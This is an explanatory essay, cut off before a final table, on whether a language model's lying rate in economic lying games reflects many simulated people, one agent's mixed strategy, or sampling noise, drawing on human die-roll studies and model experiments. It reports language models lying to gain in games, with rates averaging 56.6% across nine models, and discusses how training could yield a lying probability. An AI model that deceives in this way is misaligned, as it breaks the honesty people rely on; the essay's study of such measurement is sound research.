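# Does a language model's lying rate describe many subjects, one mixed strategy, or sampling noise?

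## How lying rates are measured in people and in language models

A lying game is an experiment in which a participant can gain by misreporting something, such as a die roll that nobody else saw. Economists and psychologists use these games to measure how often people lie. More recently, researchers have given similar games to language models, the systems behind chatbots. For both people and models, researchers usually report a lying rate, the share of answers that are lies.

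Suppose that 100 people each play such a game once, and 40 of them lie. A researcher then puts the same game to one language model 100 times, and 40 of its answers are lies. Both lying rates are 40%, but the first is a share of people, while the second is a share of answers from one system under one set of instructions. Whether the model's 40% describes many subjects, one subject's habit or an accident of how models generate text is disputed.

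### Two games for people

Much of the human evidence comes from one simple design. In *Lies in disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2013), students in Zurich rolled a six-sided die in private and typed in the result. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The students could roll again as often as they liked, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but every screen carried a reminder that only the first roll counted. The experimenters stayed out of the room and could not tell whether a given student had lied.

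What they could see was the pattern of reports across the group. Honest students would claim each payoff about one time in six. The 389 students who played the basic version for the first time did something else:

| Payoff claimed (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Expected if all are honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

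Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi use this distribution to estimate the shares of honest people and maximal liars. Nobody gains by claiming zero, so they treat the 6.4% who did as honest people who had rolled a 6. Honest people roll all six numbers equally often, so the honest group is about six times as large, or 39% of the students. The true figure is lower if a few people claimed zero after rolling something better. Maximal liars, who would claim 5 francs whatever they rolled, make up at most 22%. Of all students, 35% claimed 5 francs and 17% would have rolled a 5 anyway, which leaves 18%. This is multiplied by 6/5 because one maximal liar in six rolls a 5 and has no need to lie.

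The surplus of 4s points to partial liars, people who lied but claimed one franc less than the maximum. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi put them at about 20% of the students and suggest that these students wanted to disguise the lie and keep a favourable view of themselves. The three shares are rough estimates and add up to only about 80%, which leaves the remaining students unclassified.

In a control session, 34 students chose a payoff without rolling a die, so they had nothing to lie about. 85% took the full 5 francs and the rest took less, evidently for reasons other than honesty. This is a reason for some caution about treating the low claims as honest.

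The same researchers also studied 111 people who returned to play again. The share claiming 4 or 5 francs rose from 52% to 77%. But among the 25 people who claimed 3 francs or less the second time, first reports had been spread almost evenly over the six payoffs, as honest reports would be. From this, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that at least 35% of the returning players were honest regardless of temptation.

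The other common design, the sender-receiver game, gives the participant another person to lie to. In the version used in *Deception* (Gneezy, 2005), the sender knows how much each of two options would pay both players, but the receiver does not. The sender tells the receiver, truthfully or falsely, which option is better for the receiver, who then chooses. Here the experimenter knows the truth and can mark each message as true or false, but the sender's intention is harder to determine. *Gender differences in lying in sender-receiver games* (Capraro, 2018) points out that a sender who expects disbelief may tell the truth in order to deceive, and describes a variant that removes this possibility by giving the receiver no choice.

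The measured lying rate depends on the design of the experiment. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, note that in sender-receiver games, people lie more when they have more to gain, while in die-roll games a larger prize has generally made no difference. They suspected that people in die-roll games feared exposure, so they asked participants to think of a number, roll a die, and report whether the two matched, which nobody could check. People lied more in this version, and larger prizes led to more lying.

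Their explanation is that each person has their own aversion to lying, anywhere from zero to infinite, and lies when the gain outweighs that aversion plus any fear of exposure. If that is right, a human lying rate of 40% means that lying is worth it to 40% of the people at these stakes.

### Estimating lies that nobody sees

When outcomes are private, researchers infer the lying rate from the surplus of winning reports. Let *q* be the probability that a truthful report wins, and *r* the share of participants who report a win. Then

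lying rate = (*r* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

The numerator is the surplus of wins over the number expected by luck. The denominator is the share of participants expected to lose, who therefore had a reason to lie. Garbarino, Slonim and Villeval (2018), in *A Method to Estimate Mean Lying Rates and Their Full Distribution*, credit this general form to Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond.

In a coin game that pays for heads, *q* is 0.5. If 70 out of 100 players report heads, the surplus is 20 percentage points, which means about 20 players lied. Only the players who saw tails had a reason to lie, and there were about 50 of them, so the lying rate among them is about 20 out of 50, or 40%.

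The estimated lying rate also depends on what counts as a win. If only a 5 counts in the Zurich reports, the formula again gives 22%, the share of maximal liars. If claims of 4 and 5 francs both count, *r* is 62%, *q* is one third, and the estimated lying rate for the same students is 43%.

This relies on two assumptions, one of which is that nobody lies downwards by reporting a loss after a win. That looks safe for people. Garbarino and colleagues mention an experiment in which a die secretly transmitted each roll to the experimenter, and players under-reported in 9 of 2,880 cases.

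The other assumption is that the group had average luck, which is much less reliable when the group is small. If two of four players report heads, the formula gives a lying rate of zero, yet there is a one-in-four chance that only one coin landed heads and somebody lied. Garbarino and colleagues proposed a correction that averages over every possible number of true heads. In *True lies*, Hugh-Jones (2019) tested the correction by simulation and found that its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 71% of the time. He advises using standard intervals for groups of about 100 or more and considering Bayesian ones, which start from a prior guess about the rate, for smaller groups.

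Hugh-Jones also points out that researchers mostly want to know the probability that a participant would lie on seeing tails, and that the same probability can describe different populations. An estimate of 40% could mean that each person who sees tails lies with probability 40%, or that 40% of people always lie when it pays and the other 60% never do. If everyone plays once, both populations produce the same distribution of reports, so more data of that kind can't distinguish them. Some of the ambiguity in a model's lying rate was therefore already present in the human experiments.

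### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the pick. As *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) explains, a setting below one makes the likeliest tokens even likelier, while a setting higher than one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. At zero, the software takes the top-ranked token every time.

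One answer drawn this way is a sample. Researchers usually repeat the prompt in a fresh conversation for each sample, so the model has no record of its earlier answers. Foster tested whether models can randomize their choices in simple games. For each wording of a prompt, he drew 40 replies from three models run on his own hardware and 10 from each of three commercial models.

If the model has to answer with a single token, such as A for the truth or B for the lie, its lying rate over many samples approaches the probability of B at that temperature, which is fixed before any sample is drawn. Drawing more samples only makes the estimate more precise. Many models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token of the reasoning is then sampled at random too, and two samples may end in different answers because an early sentence differed between them.

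All 100 samples in the opening example use the same model, prompt and settings, and only the random picks differ. A hundred people differ in upbringing, need for money and views on lying, which are natural explanations for their different answers.

The fresh conversation is important because models that see their previous choices may not answer independently. When Foster asked six models to mix two options equally and showed them their own previous choices, five switched options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas a fair coin would switch about half the time. Those five still chose each option close to 50% of the time overall.

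Pooling replies to different wordings can also mislead. In one version of Foster's game, Gemma 4, which he ran on his own hardware, reasoned before answering and then chose the first-listed option in all 1,440 replies. Because each option came first in half of the prompts, each option's pooled share was exactly 50%, even though the answer to any single prompt never varied. A 40% lying rate averaged over several wordings could similarly come from a model that always lies on some wordings and never on the others.

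### Lies on the page and lies that need an estimate

Some experiments put the truth in the prompt. In the games of *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), each model chooses its actual action after reading a prompt that restates the action it publicly announced and gives the number of other agents that announced the same one. Comparing the action with the announcement shows whether the model lied, so no estimator is needed. Lying rates averaged 56.6% across nine models, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

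These percentages count scenarios, not individual answers. Each scenario ran five times, and the majority answer determined whether it counted as a lie. Three lies out of five therefore count the same as five out of five, so the published rate doesn't show the variation between repeated answers, which is what the dispute is about.

Experimenters can detect individual lies in human games too. Discover's *The Many Kinds of Dishonesty* describes a study in which Pascual-Ezama and colleagues asked 172 volunteers to roll a virtual die on a website and report the result. The volunteers did not know that the researchers ran the website and logged every roll. Sixty percent were not fully honest.

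Asking a model to toss a coin privately and report the result would not reproduce the human game, because the model has no coin. A model that answers at once generates the result in its report, so it has no earlier result to misreport. If it reasons first, it may write down one result and then report another, but anyone who can read the reasoning can see that lie.

The estimator can also be wrong here because it needs a value for *q*, and an imagined coin may not be fair. Foster instructed models to choose between two letters with equal probability, in a task with no prize and nothing to lie about. Answering immediately, Qwen3.8 picked the letter named in the instruction 66.5% of the time, Gemma 4 75.2% and Nemotron 81.0%. If a model's imagined coin favoured heads as strongly as Gemma 4 favoured the named letter, a researcher who assumed a fair coin would calculate a lying rate of about 50%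 even if the model had told no lies.

Stating the outcome in the prompt avoids these problems and makes the lying rate easier to measure, but it also changes the game somewhat. The human die game depends on the player's belief that nobody else knows the roll, and an experimenter who writes the roll into the prompt obviously knows it.

### Three readings of the same number

Suppose the measurement is sound, and 40 of 100 samples from one model, in fresh conversations with the same prompt, really are lies.

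On the population reading, each sample stands for a different person, and the lying rate is the share of people who lied. The 100 samples correspond to 100 participants, 40 of whom lied.

On the mixed-strategy reading, a single agent lies with 40% probability. The name comes from game theory, where a player with a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random, with a fixed probability for each.

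If the lying rate reflects sampling noise, the model has one typical answer to this prompt, which is the truth in this case, and the 40 lies are by-products of sampling. Changing the temperature could then change the lying rate without changing the typical answer.

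## The view that each sample stands for a different person

This view starts from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Millions of people wrote that text, and they presumably differ in honesty as the students in Zurich did. Suppose a passage breaks off just before someone who rolled a 2 reports the result. Some writers would have continued with a 2 and others with a 5. A model that predicts such passages well has to give each continuation roughly its probability in the text, so sampling the model 100 times would resemble recruiting 100 strangers.

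Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, state this idea formally. They write the probability of the next utterance *u* in a conversation *c* as

p(*u* | *c*) = ∫ p(*u* | *c*, *z*) p(*z* | *c*) d*z*

where *z* is the state of the speaker, including beliefs, emotions and goals. The formula works like a two-stage draw: choose a speaker who fits the conversation, then choose what that speaker would say. Pretraining pushes a model towards this distribution because its prediction errors are smallest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A short prompt says little about who is speaking, so many speakers fit it, and the answers should vary about as widely as people's do. This assumes that the text represents people fairly and that training has worked almost perfectly.

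Kang and colleagues compared seven base models, which have only been pretrained, with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and answer as assistants. Each model wrote the human speaker's next turn in conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads and chats with AI systems. A model that has learned how people write should assign about as much probability to the real human turns as to its own. The base models came close to this, but the instruction-tuned models assigned high probability to their own text and much lower to the human text.

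The result supports the population reading for base models, but it concerns how people word their messages, not whether they lie when lying would benefit them. Kang and colleagues argue that instruction tuning removes the mixture, because developers want one consistent voice and similar answers. Chat models such as Gemini 3 Flash, one of the models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, have been instruction-tuned. If the argument is right, 100 samples from such a model are more like 100 interviews with one assistant than interviews with 100 different people.

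### Three conceptions of a model's identity

Economists who use language models as experimental subjects have not agreed on whom the model represents. Liang's *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) distinguishes three views.

A model could be a representative agent, whose answers correspond to the most common human response. Liang connects this view with a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues, who had chatbots play standard economic games and described the differences among a model's answers as variation within one subject. On this view, a model's lying rate might indicate what people typically do, but it would show little about how they differ.

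Under the population reading, a model represents the whole human population, and each answer is a random draw from the range of human behaviour. Liang names no study that adopts this reading and notes that Mei and colleagues found far less variation among model answers than among people.

A model could also be a collection of identities, able to imitate many kinds of people when a prompt evokes them. Liang assigns two early studies to this view, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) and *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023).

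Mei and colleagues also observed such effects in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The model accepted offers as low as $1 when the prompt told it to act as a mathematician, but usually demanded $50 out of $100 when told to act as a legislator. The same study therefore fits two of Liang's conceptions, and which one applies seems to depend on how the researcher uses the prompt.

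### Names and political views

The practice of giving each simulated subject a persona grew out of the studies by Aher and Horton. Aher and colleagues made 1,000 names by combining "Mr." and "Ms." with 500 surnames, 100 from each of five racial groups in US census data. In their version of the ultimatum game, the prompt described one named person's offer to another and stopped where the second person decides. They recorded the model's probabilities of "accept" and "reject" for 10,000 pairs of names at each of eleven possible offers. These probabilities are the shares that unlimited sampling would give. With text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, average acceptance rose with the size of the offer, much as it does among people.

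They also checked whether a name had a stable effect. Acceptance probabilities for offers from $1 to $4 correlated above 0.9 across pairs, as did those for offers from $6 to $9. If names only added noise, a pair that was unusually likely to accept $2 would be no more likely than other pairs to accept $3.

A stable effect is some evidence that names act like different subjects, but the differences may be crude. Simulated men accepted a $2 offer from a woman 60% of the time on average, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man 20% of the time. Human studies do not consistently find such gender differences, so the titles may have evoked stereotypes about men and women more than individuals. The probabilities are also a problem for the population reading, because if each sample is a different person, then a 20% chance that Ms. Huang accepts means that her name stands for many people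 instead of one.

In another experiment, changing the names produced hardly any variety in the answers. Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants general-knowledge questions that people usually get wrong in different ways, such as the melting temperature of aluminium. With one later model, most participants answered all ten questions exactly right. Aher and colleagues suspected that training for truthfulness caused this, which fits the later argument about instruction tuning.

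Horton and colleagues varied political identity instead. They asked GPT-4 to rate how fair it is for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, and began each prompt with one of six identities, from socialist to libertarian. For each identity and each of four price rises, they collected 100 answers at temperature 1. GPT-4 judged the price rises more harshly when given a left-wing identity. In about half of the 24 combinations, all 100 answers were the same.

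Most of the variety here came from changing the persona. In half the cases, repeating a prompt added no variety. The overall distribution therefore depends on how many socialists and libertarians the researcher includes. In the original survey, 82% of people thought a rise from $15 to $20 was unfair, but the survey report contains little information about their politics, so there is no obvious mix of personas to compare them with.

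Horton and colleagues treat repeated draws as separate agents in one experiment and as one agent's decisions in another. In the shovel experiment, they report the 100 answers from each persona as proportions of agents. In an experiment on dividing a road-safety budget, they create 24 agents and give each one four versions of the question, which they describe as a within-subject design.

A lying experiment could follow the persona method by describing a different person in each of 100 prompts and drawing one answer per prompt. If 40 of the answers were lies, the 40% lying rate would be a share of the described people, whether or not real people who fit those descriptions would lie. Drawing 100 answers from one unchanged prompt is different because nothing in the prompt distinguishes one sample from the next.

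### Do assigned personas behave like people?

The current version of the Horton study, revised in 2026, includes a more demanding test using dictator games, in which one player chooses between two divisions of money and the other has no say. Without personas, four models made choices quite unlike those of the human players. The researchers then told each model to care only about fairness, only about the total payoff, or only about its own payoff. The models followed these instructions almost perfectly.

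Next they looked for the mixture of the three personas that best matched the human choices. For GPT-4o it was 53% self-interested, 37% concerned with the total and 10% concerned with fairness. They then sampled 100 agents from each model's mixture and tested them on two-stage games they had not used when choosing the shares. The mean squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without personas.

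The same procedure could match a human lying rate of 40% by making 40% of the personas dishonest. That match would not be evidence about the model, because the researcher chose that percentage. If the mixture also predicts how people play a new game, that is evidence that it captures something about people. But researchers assembled the mixture and fitted it to human data, so its success is no reason to think that the model contains the same mixture when the prompt mentions no persona.

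Personas based on real people have had partial success. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) describes games in which two players try either to give the same answer or to give different ones. The researchers drew 50 people from their human sample and, for each one, told the models they were playing for someone of that person's gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education. The models' results moved closer to the human results, but the models still did much worse than people when the aim was to differ. This is some evidence against treating 50 personas as 50 people, since people of different backgrounds should find it easy to give different answers.

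*Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) reports similarly mixed results with personas built from 21 measures of economic behaviour. In the ultimatum game, the personas improved the match with human behaviour mainly for players who respond to offers, and a discrepancy remained for players who make them.

*Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) also reports that invented personas diversify a model's behaviour but predict individuals imprecisely. A set of personas could therefore produce the right share of liars but misidentify who lies. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, goes further and claims that personas have not closed the gap between models and people in strategic games. Teo attributes this to training text that contains worked solutions to famous games, which models reproduce. The survey behind the claim takes many of its figures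 from abstracts, so it is better evidence of the direction of the differences than of their size.

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to supporting the population reading, because it used no personas. The researchers ran Llama 3.1, a small instruction-tuned model, 20 times on each of 121 two-player games that more than 500 people had played at a festival in Barcelona. Across the games, Llama's cooperation rates correlated at 0.89 with the human rates, and its average was 40%, compared with 48% for people.

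But a single agent could produce much the same pattern. The original researchers sorted the festival players into types, and the largest, with 30% of players, cooperated only when a lone cooperator would earn at least as much as the player who defected. Llama's cooperation was also concentrated in those games. One agent that usually followed this rule would cooperate in roughly the same games as the festival players did overall, without representing the other types. Cera Palatsi and colleagues claim only to reproduce aggregate patterns, and in reviewing earlier work they say each model instance effectively acts as a single subject.

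The match also depended on the procedure and the model. When Llama had to answer with just a letter, its choices looked almost random. The human pattern appeared clearly only after the researchers guided Llama through the reasoning and used a second model to discard illogical answers. Under the same procedure, Qwen's choices were closer to the game-theoretic solution than to people's choices.

A researcher without the human data could not have known that Llama was the better stand-in. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out an econometric framework for using model outputs in research, similarly concludes from theory that simulated subjects can replace people in an estimate only if they reproduce human behaviour without error. Its practical remedy is to collect responses from at least some real people.

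### Characters that the text has not yet settled

The role-play account offers a different explanation of why one prompt can produce both lies and truthful answers. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a model continues a conversation as some character that fits the text so far. Usually many characters fit, and the model does not commit to one at the start. Each new piece of text rules some out.

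Shanahan and colleagues use the game of 20 questions as an illustration. A human player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A model can answer every question without having chosen an object, as long as each answer is consistent with the earlier ones. If the user asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits the answers equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way.

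The account does not cover lying games, but it has fairly clear implications for them. Suppose the die in the prompt shows a 2 and reporting a 5 pays more. Both honest and dishonest characters fit this prompt, but a report of 5 rules out the honest ones. Over many fresh conversations, the lying rate would be the combined weight of the characters who lie. If the conversation continued for another round, a model that had just lied should be more likely to lie again, since only dishonest characters would still fit. A fresh conversation would restore the original weights.

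Foster's models tended to switch options when they could see their previous choices, and a tendency like that could make a stable character hard to detect.

The wording of the prompt should also have a large effect. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model that plays a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows only the car's mileage and another knows only its age, so the dealer should lie to each about the fact that buyer doesn't know. Repeated answers to the same buyer might vary very little. A prompt that clearly establishes a dishonest character should therefore give a lying rate near 100%, while a rate of 40% suggests that the prompt has left open which character the model is playing.

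Even if this account is correct, a character is not a member of the human population. Shanahan and colleagues trace the available characters to novels, screenplays, biographies and news articles as well as ordinary conversation. Fictional swindlers may be far more common in these sources than swindlers are in life. The account also concerns base models, and Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well it applies after further training.

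### One uncertain speaker or many speakers

The fact that many people wrote the training text doesn't show that each sample stands for a different person. Suppose a story says that Ms. Huang has rolled a 2 and is about to report the result, and a model gives a 40% probability to a lie. The story has only one Ms. Huang, so 100 samples would be 100 guesses about what she does. The 40% expresses uncertainty about her, much as a 40% chance of rain expresses uncertainty about one afternoon.

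A good reply to this is that uncertainty about one unknown member of a group and variation within the group lead to the same number. If 40% of students lie and a forecaster knows only that Ms. Huang is a student, the forecaster should assign a 40% probability that she lies. A model's lying rate could therefore be a sound estimate of the share of liars even if no individual sample stood for a person.

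But this works only if the model represents the right group of people and its probabilities match how often they lie. Even then, the lying rate does not show how lying is distributed among them, as Hugh-Jones pointed out for human data. Kang and colleagues' formula does not show this either, because the speaker's state includes passing emotions and goals as well as lasting traits.

The probabilities may also measure how often people write something rather than how often it happens. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, consider a coin that is biased towards heads. A model that has learned to imitate text will say "heads" as often as writers do in similar passages, which may differ from how often the coin lands heads. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, for example, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. People may likewise write about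 lies more or less often than they tell them.

A model trained to give correct answers should instead choose the most likely outcome. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the model's best policy is to predict heads on every toss. Similarly, if 40% of a group lie, the best guess about any one participant drawn from it is that they tell the truth. A model that always made the best guess would therefore have a lying rate of zero.

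Actual chat models may fall between these cases. Wagner and Abend explain that reward-based training favours the highest-scoring answer, but developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained distribution, so some of the original spread of answers can survive. They recommend asking the model to state a probability if that is what the researcher wants. A researcher who wants a model's estimate of how many people lie could therefore ask for the percentage instead of treating repeated samples as people.

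## The view that the lying rate is one agent's mixed strategy

One hundred samples from one model may describe a single agent that lies 40% of the time, even if they do not stand for 100 people. A mixed strategy gives each available action a fixed probability, so if a player can only lie or tell the truth, one number describes the strategy: *p*, the probability of lying. A player with *p* = 0.4 still either lies or tells the truth on each occasion, and the mixture only shows over many plays.

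### What the probability describes

Game theorists share this definition but disagree about what the probability describes. *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (Rubinstein, 1991) argues that the usual idea of a strategy as a plan of action does not match how theorists use the term, and discusses mixed strategies as one of three cases. *Lecture 14* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001), notes for economics students at Princeton, describes several interpretations of mixed strategies and finds problems with them.

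Taken literally, a mixed strategy is a deliberate decision to use a random device, as when poker players bluff at random or governments audit taxpayers at random. But in equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, every action in a player's mixture must be equally good for that player. The player could do just as well by picking one of them, so there is no obvious motive to randomize. An older explanation for randomizing, which *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* attributes to von Neumann and Morgenstern, is that it conceals the player's action from the opponent. A sender in a sender-receiver game may have this motive, because a receiver who expects a lie can do the opposite of what the message recommends, but the die-roll game has no receiver to outguess.

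Other interpretations of a mixed strategy don't require a random device. In one, the probability is the share of a large population that takes each action. This is the same as the population reading, so calling 40% a mixed strategy doesn't settle whether one agent or many produce it. In another, the probability is other people's uncertainty about a player who picks one action, much as the 40% for Ms. Huang could be a forecaster's uncertainty about her.

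Alternatively, the player's action may depend on something irrelevant to the game, such as a mood. Osborne and Rubinstein object that people usually have reasons for what they do, and that such behaviour would be fragile. If a manager's decisions depended on what the manager ate for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could change how often the manager took each action.

### People who randomize on purpose

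Some people randomize deliberately, even with no opponent to outwit. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015), participants chose between pairs of lotteries. In one part of the experiment, they knew they would face each question three times in a row, yet 71% gave different answers to the same question. For some questions, participants could also pay a small fee to settle the choice with a simulated coin flip, and 29% did so at least once.

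Of those who varied their answers when asked the same question several times in a row, 79% said they had done it on purpose, typically to hedge or diversify. They varied almost exclusively on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data cannot rule out preferences that change from one repetition to the next.

In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated the persistent variation and found that neither task difficulty nor cognitive load could explain it. The variation was related to conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of extreme outcomes.

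Neither experiment involved lying, but lying for money also involves a trade-off, between money and honesty. Some people might therefore deliberately lie in one round and tell the truth in the next. In a follow-up by Agranov and Ortoleva about dividing money among participants, 42% varied their answers over three repetitions, so this behaviour is not limited to lotteries.

### A probability that comes from training

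The strongest case for applying the idea of a mixed strategy to language models does not require them to deliberate about randomizing. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of text, determined by the model's trainable weights. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats the random choice of a token as a separate function, which combines the model's probabilities with a random number from outside the model. Given the same probabilities and random number, the function always returns the same token.

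If a model answers with a single token and gives the lie a probability of 40%, a random number determines whether a particular sample is a lie. But the 40% comes from the model's weights, which training produced. Similarly, a poker player who bluffs whenever the second hand of a watch is in a certain range gets the randomness from outside, but the bluffing rate is still part of the player's strategy.

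Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions, call a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation a stochastic policy. Developers who train a language model this way adjust exactly such a rule. If a lie earns *R*<sub>lie</sub> on average and the truth earns *R*<sub>truth</sub>, the expected reward is

*p* *R*<sub>lie</sub> + (1 − *p*) *R*<sub>truth</sub>

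This is a straight line in *p*, so the best *p* is 0 or 1 unless the two rewards are equal. The penalty that Wagner and Abend describe, for moving too far from the pretrained distribution, changes this. Suppose that it is a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and that the pretrained model lied with probability *p*₀. The best *p* then satisfies

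*p* / (1 − *p*) = [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)] × exp[(*R*<sub>lie</sub> − *R*<sub>truth</sub>) / β]

If the pretrained model lied half the time and telling the truth earns 0.4β more reward than lying, the trained model lies about 40% of the time. The calculation is idealized, because training rarely reaches the optimum and may never have included a lying game. But it shows how a 40% probability could result from training without any reasoning about probabilities.

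Every model has some probability of lying for a given prompt and temperature. If a mixed strategy is nothing more than this probability, no evidence could count against the view that the lying rate is a mixed strategy. To be informative, the view should predict that the probability stays roughly the same when the prompt is reworded without changing the game, and that it changes when the incentives change.

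### A game that calls for randomizing

Foster's experiment is relevant to both predictions, although it did not use a lying game. Six models played asymmetric matching pennies, in which the Row player tries to match the Column player's choice and the Column player tries to avoid a match. The models were Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and three commercial ones: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

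In one version, the prizes were as follows (the prompt described them, but nobody received any money):

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $800, Column $100 | Row $100, Column $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $100, Column $200 | Row $200, Column $100 |

The $800 prize is *k* times a base prize of $100, with *k* = 8. Foster also used *k* = 2 and *k* = 4, and base prizes of $10 and $1,000.

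In equilibrium, each player's mixture must leave the other player indifferent. If Row plays Top with probability *t*, Column expects 100*t* + 200(1 − *t*) dollars from Left and 200*t* + 100(1 − *t*) from Right. These are equal when *t* = 1/2, whatever the value of *k*. The same calculation for Row shows that Column should play Left with probability 1/*k*. Raising Row's big prize should therefore change Column's behaviour but not Row's.

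Foster wrote 12 prompt variants for each version of the game by changing the letters that named the actions, which letter went with which action, and the order of the list. The prompts did not mention equilibrium or tell the model to randomize.

When the models reasoned before answering, they responded to Row's prize as people do. At *k* = 8, they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies as Row, compared with an equilibrium share of 50%. Foster took the game from a human study by Goeree and Holt, in which 96% of players chose Top.

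Repeating the prompt usually made no difference. For 65 of the 72 prompt versions at *k* = 4 and *k* = 8, Gemma 4 played Top in all 40 replies. At *k* = 2, where the payoffs favour neither action, it always chose the first-listed option. The other five models did the same in at least 96% of their replies.

Foster also read 68 replies in which the models had reasoned. All 16 from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8 worked out the equilibrium mixture correctly and then gave reasons for one action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, continued "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top. A player using a mixed strategy also has to choose one action each time, so the evidence against mixing is that nearly all the replies to the same prompt chose the same action.

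### Where the answers did vary

Answers without reasoning varied more, but their probabilities depended heavily on how the game was presented. As Row with a base prize of $100 and *k* = 8, Qwen3.8 played Top in 35% of replies when Top had the letter Q and came first, and in 95% when it had the letter K and came second. Its average over all 12 variants was 67%, far from both rates. For each of 36 combinations of model, role and prizes, Foster tested whether the variants could share one probability, and rejected this in 35.

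Raising the temperature made the answers to each prompt more varied. For Qwen3.8, the average share of replies choosing that prompt's less common action rose from 9% at a temperature of 0.25 to 31% at 1.25. Higher temperatures moved action rates towards one half regardless of the equilibrium. At *k* = 8, this brought Qwen3.8 closer to equilibrium as Row, where the equilibrium probability is one half. But it moved Gemma 4 further from equilibrium as Column, where it played Left 31.7% of the time, up from 28.1%, and the equilibrium is 12.5%. A strategy should depend on the game, so this part of the variation looks more like a by-product of the temperature setting than a mixed strategy.

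The Column role offers the best evidence for a learned probability. With reasoning, Gemma 4 played Left in 16.2% of replies at *k* = 4 and 14.7% at *k* = 8, and Haiku did so in 19.4% and 16.7%. At *k* = 4 with a $100 base prize, Gemma 4's share of Left ranged from 10% to 27.5% across 12 wordings of the prompt, a spread no wider than chance would produce if every wording had the same probability of Left.

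Gemma 4 responded less well to incentives. It played Left about half the time at *k* = 2 and much less at *k* = 4, as equilibrium requires. But its behaviour hardly changed between *k* = 4 and *k* = 8, although the equilibrium probability of Left falls from 25% to 12.5%.

Foster read ten of Gemma 4's Column replies. In five, the model chose Left after concluding that Column would earn $100 either way and breaking the tie by the two players' joint earnings. In the other five, it predicted that the large prize would attract Row to Top and chose the best response, Right. It did not decide to randomize in any of the ten, which suggests that the variation came from which argument its reasoning reached.

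This resembles the manager whose decisions depend on breakfast, except that here the decisions depend on randomly sampled words. It fits less well with Rubinstein's own view that an equilibrium strategy includes the considerations that make the plan optimal. The considerations in these replies supported a single action rather than a plan to play Left about 15% of the time.

### Randomizing on request

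A model might choose the wrong mixture or fail to carry out the one it chose. To separate these problems, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told the models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability. He used nine probabilities from 1% to 99%.

When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, they nearly always chose the more likely letter. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 did so in all 3,840 of their replies, and Haiku and Gemini did so in all 960 of theirs. Luna chose the less likely letter 6 times in 960, and Nemotron 46 times in 3,840. Across all nine probabilities, 64.5% of Gemma 4's replies contained phrases describing the result of an imagined draw. If those draws had been fair, some would have favoured the less likely letter.

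Without reasoning, Nemotron made a different mistake. When told to choose a particular letter with 1% probability, it chose that letter 56% of the time.

Showing the models their earlier choices led some of them to fill quotas. When told to choose one letter with a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 ten-decision sequences. With independent draws, that would happen in about 12. Nemotron and the commercial models mostly kept choosing the likelier letter. A lying game with several rounds in one conversation could have the same problem. A model that lied in exactly three rounds out of ten would have a 30% lying rate, but once it had told three lies, it would tell the truth in every remaining round.

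Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. In the task with stated probabilities, they used it in almost every decision and generally converted the number into a choice correctly. Haiku's average error fell from 16.8 to 2.1 percentage points, and Gemma 4's from 17.6 to 0.9. Perfect randomization would produce errors of about this size in samples that large.

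In the matching pennies game, the tool helped only when the models chose to use it. The figures below are for the Row role at *k* = 8, where the equilibrium share of Top is 50%:

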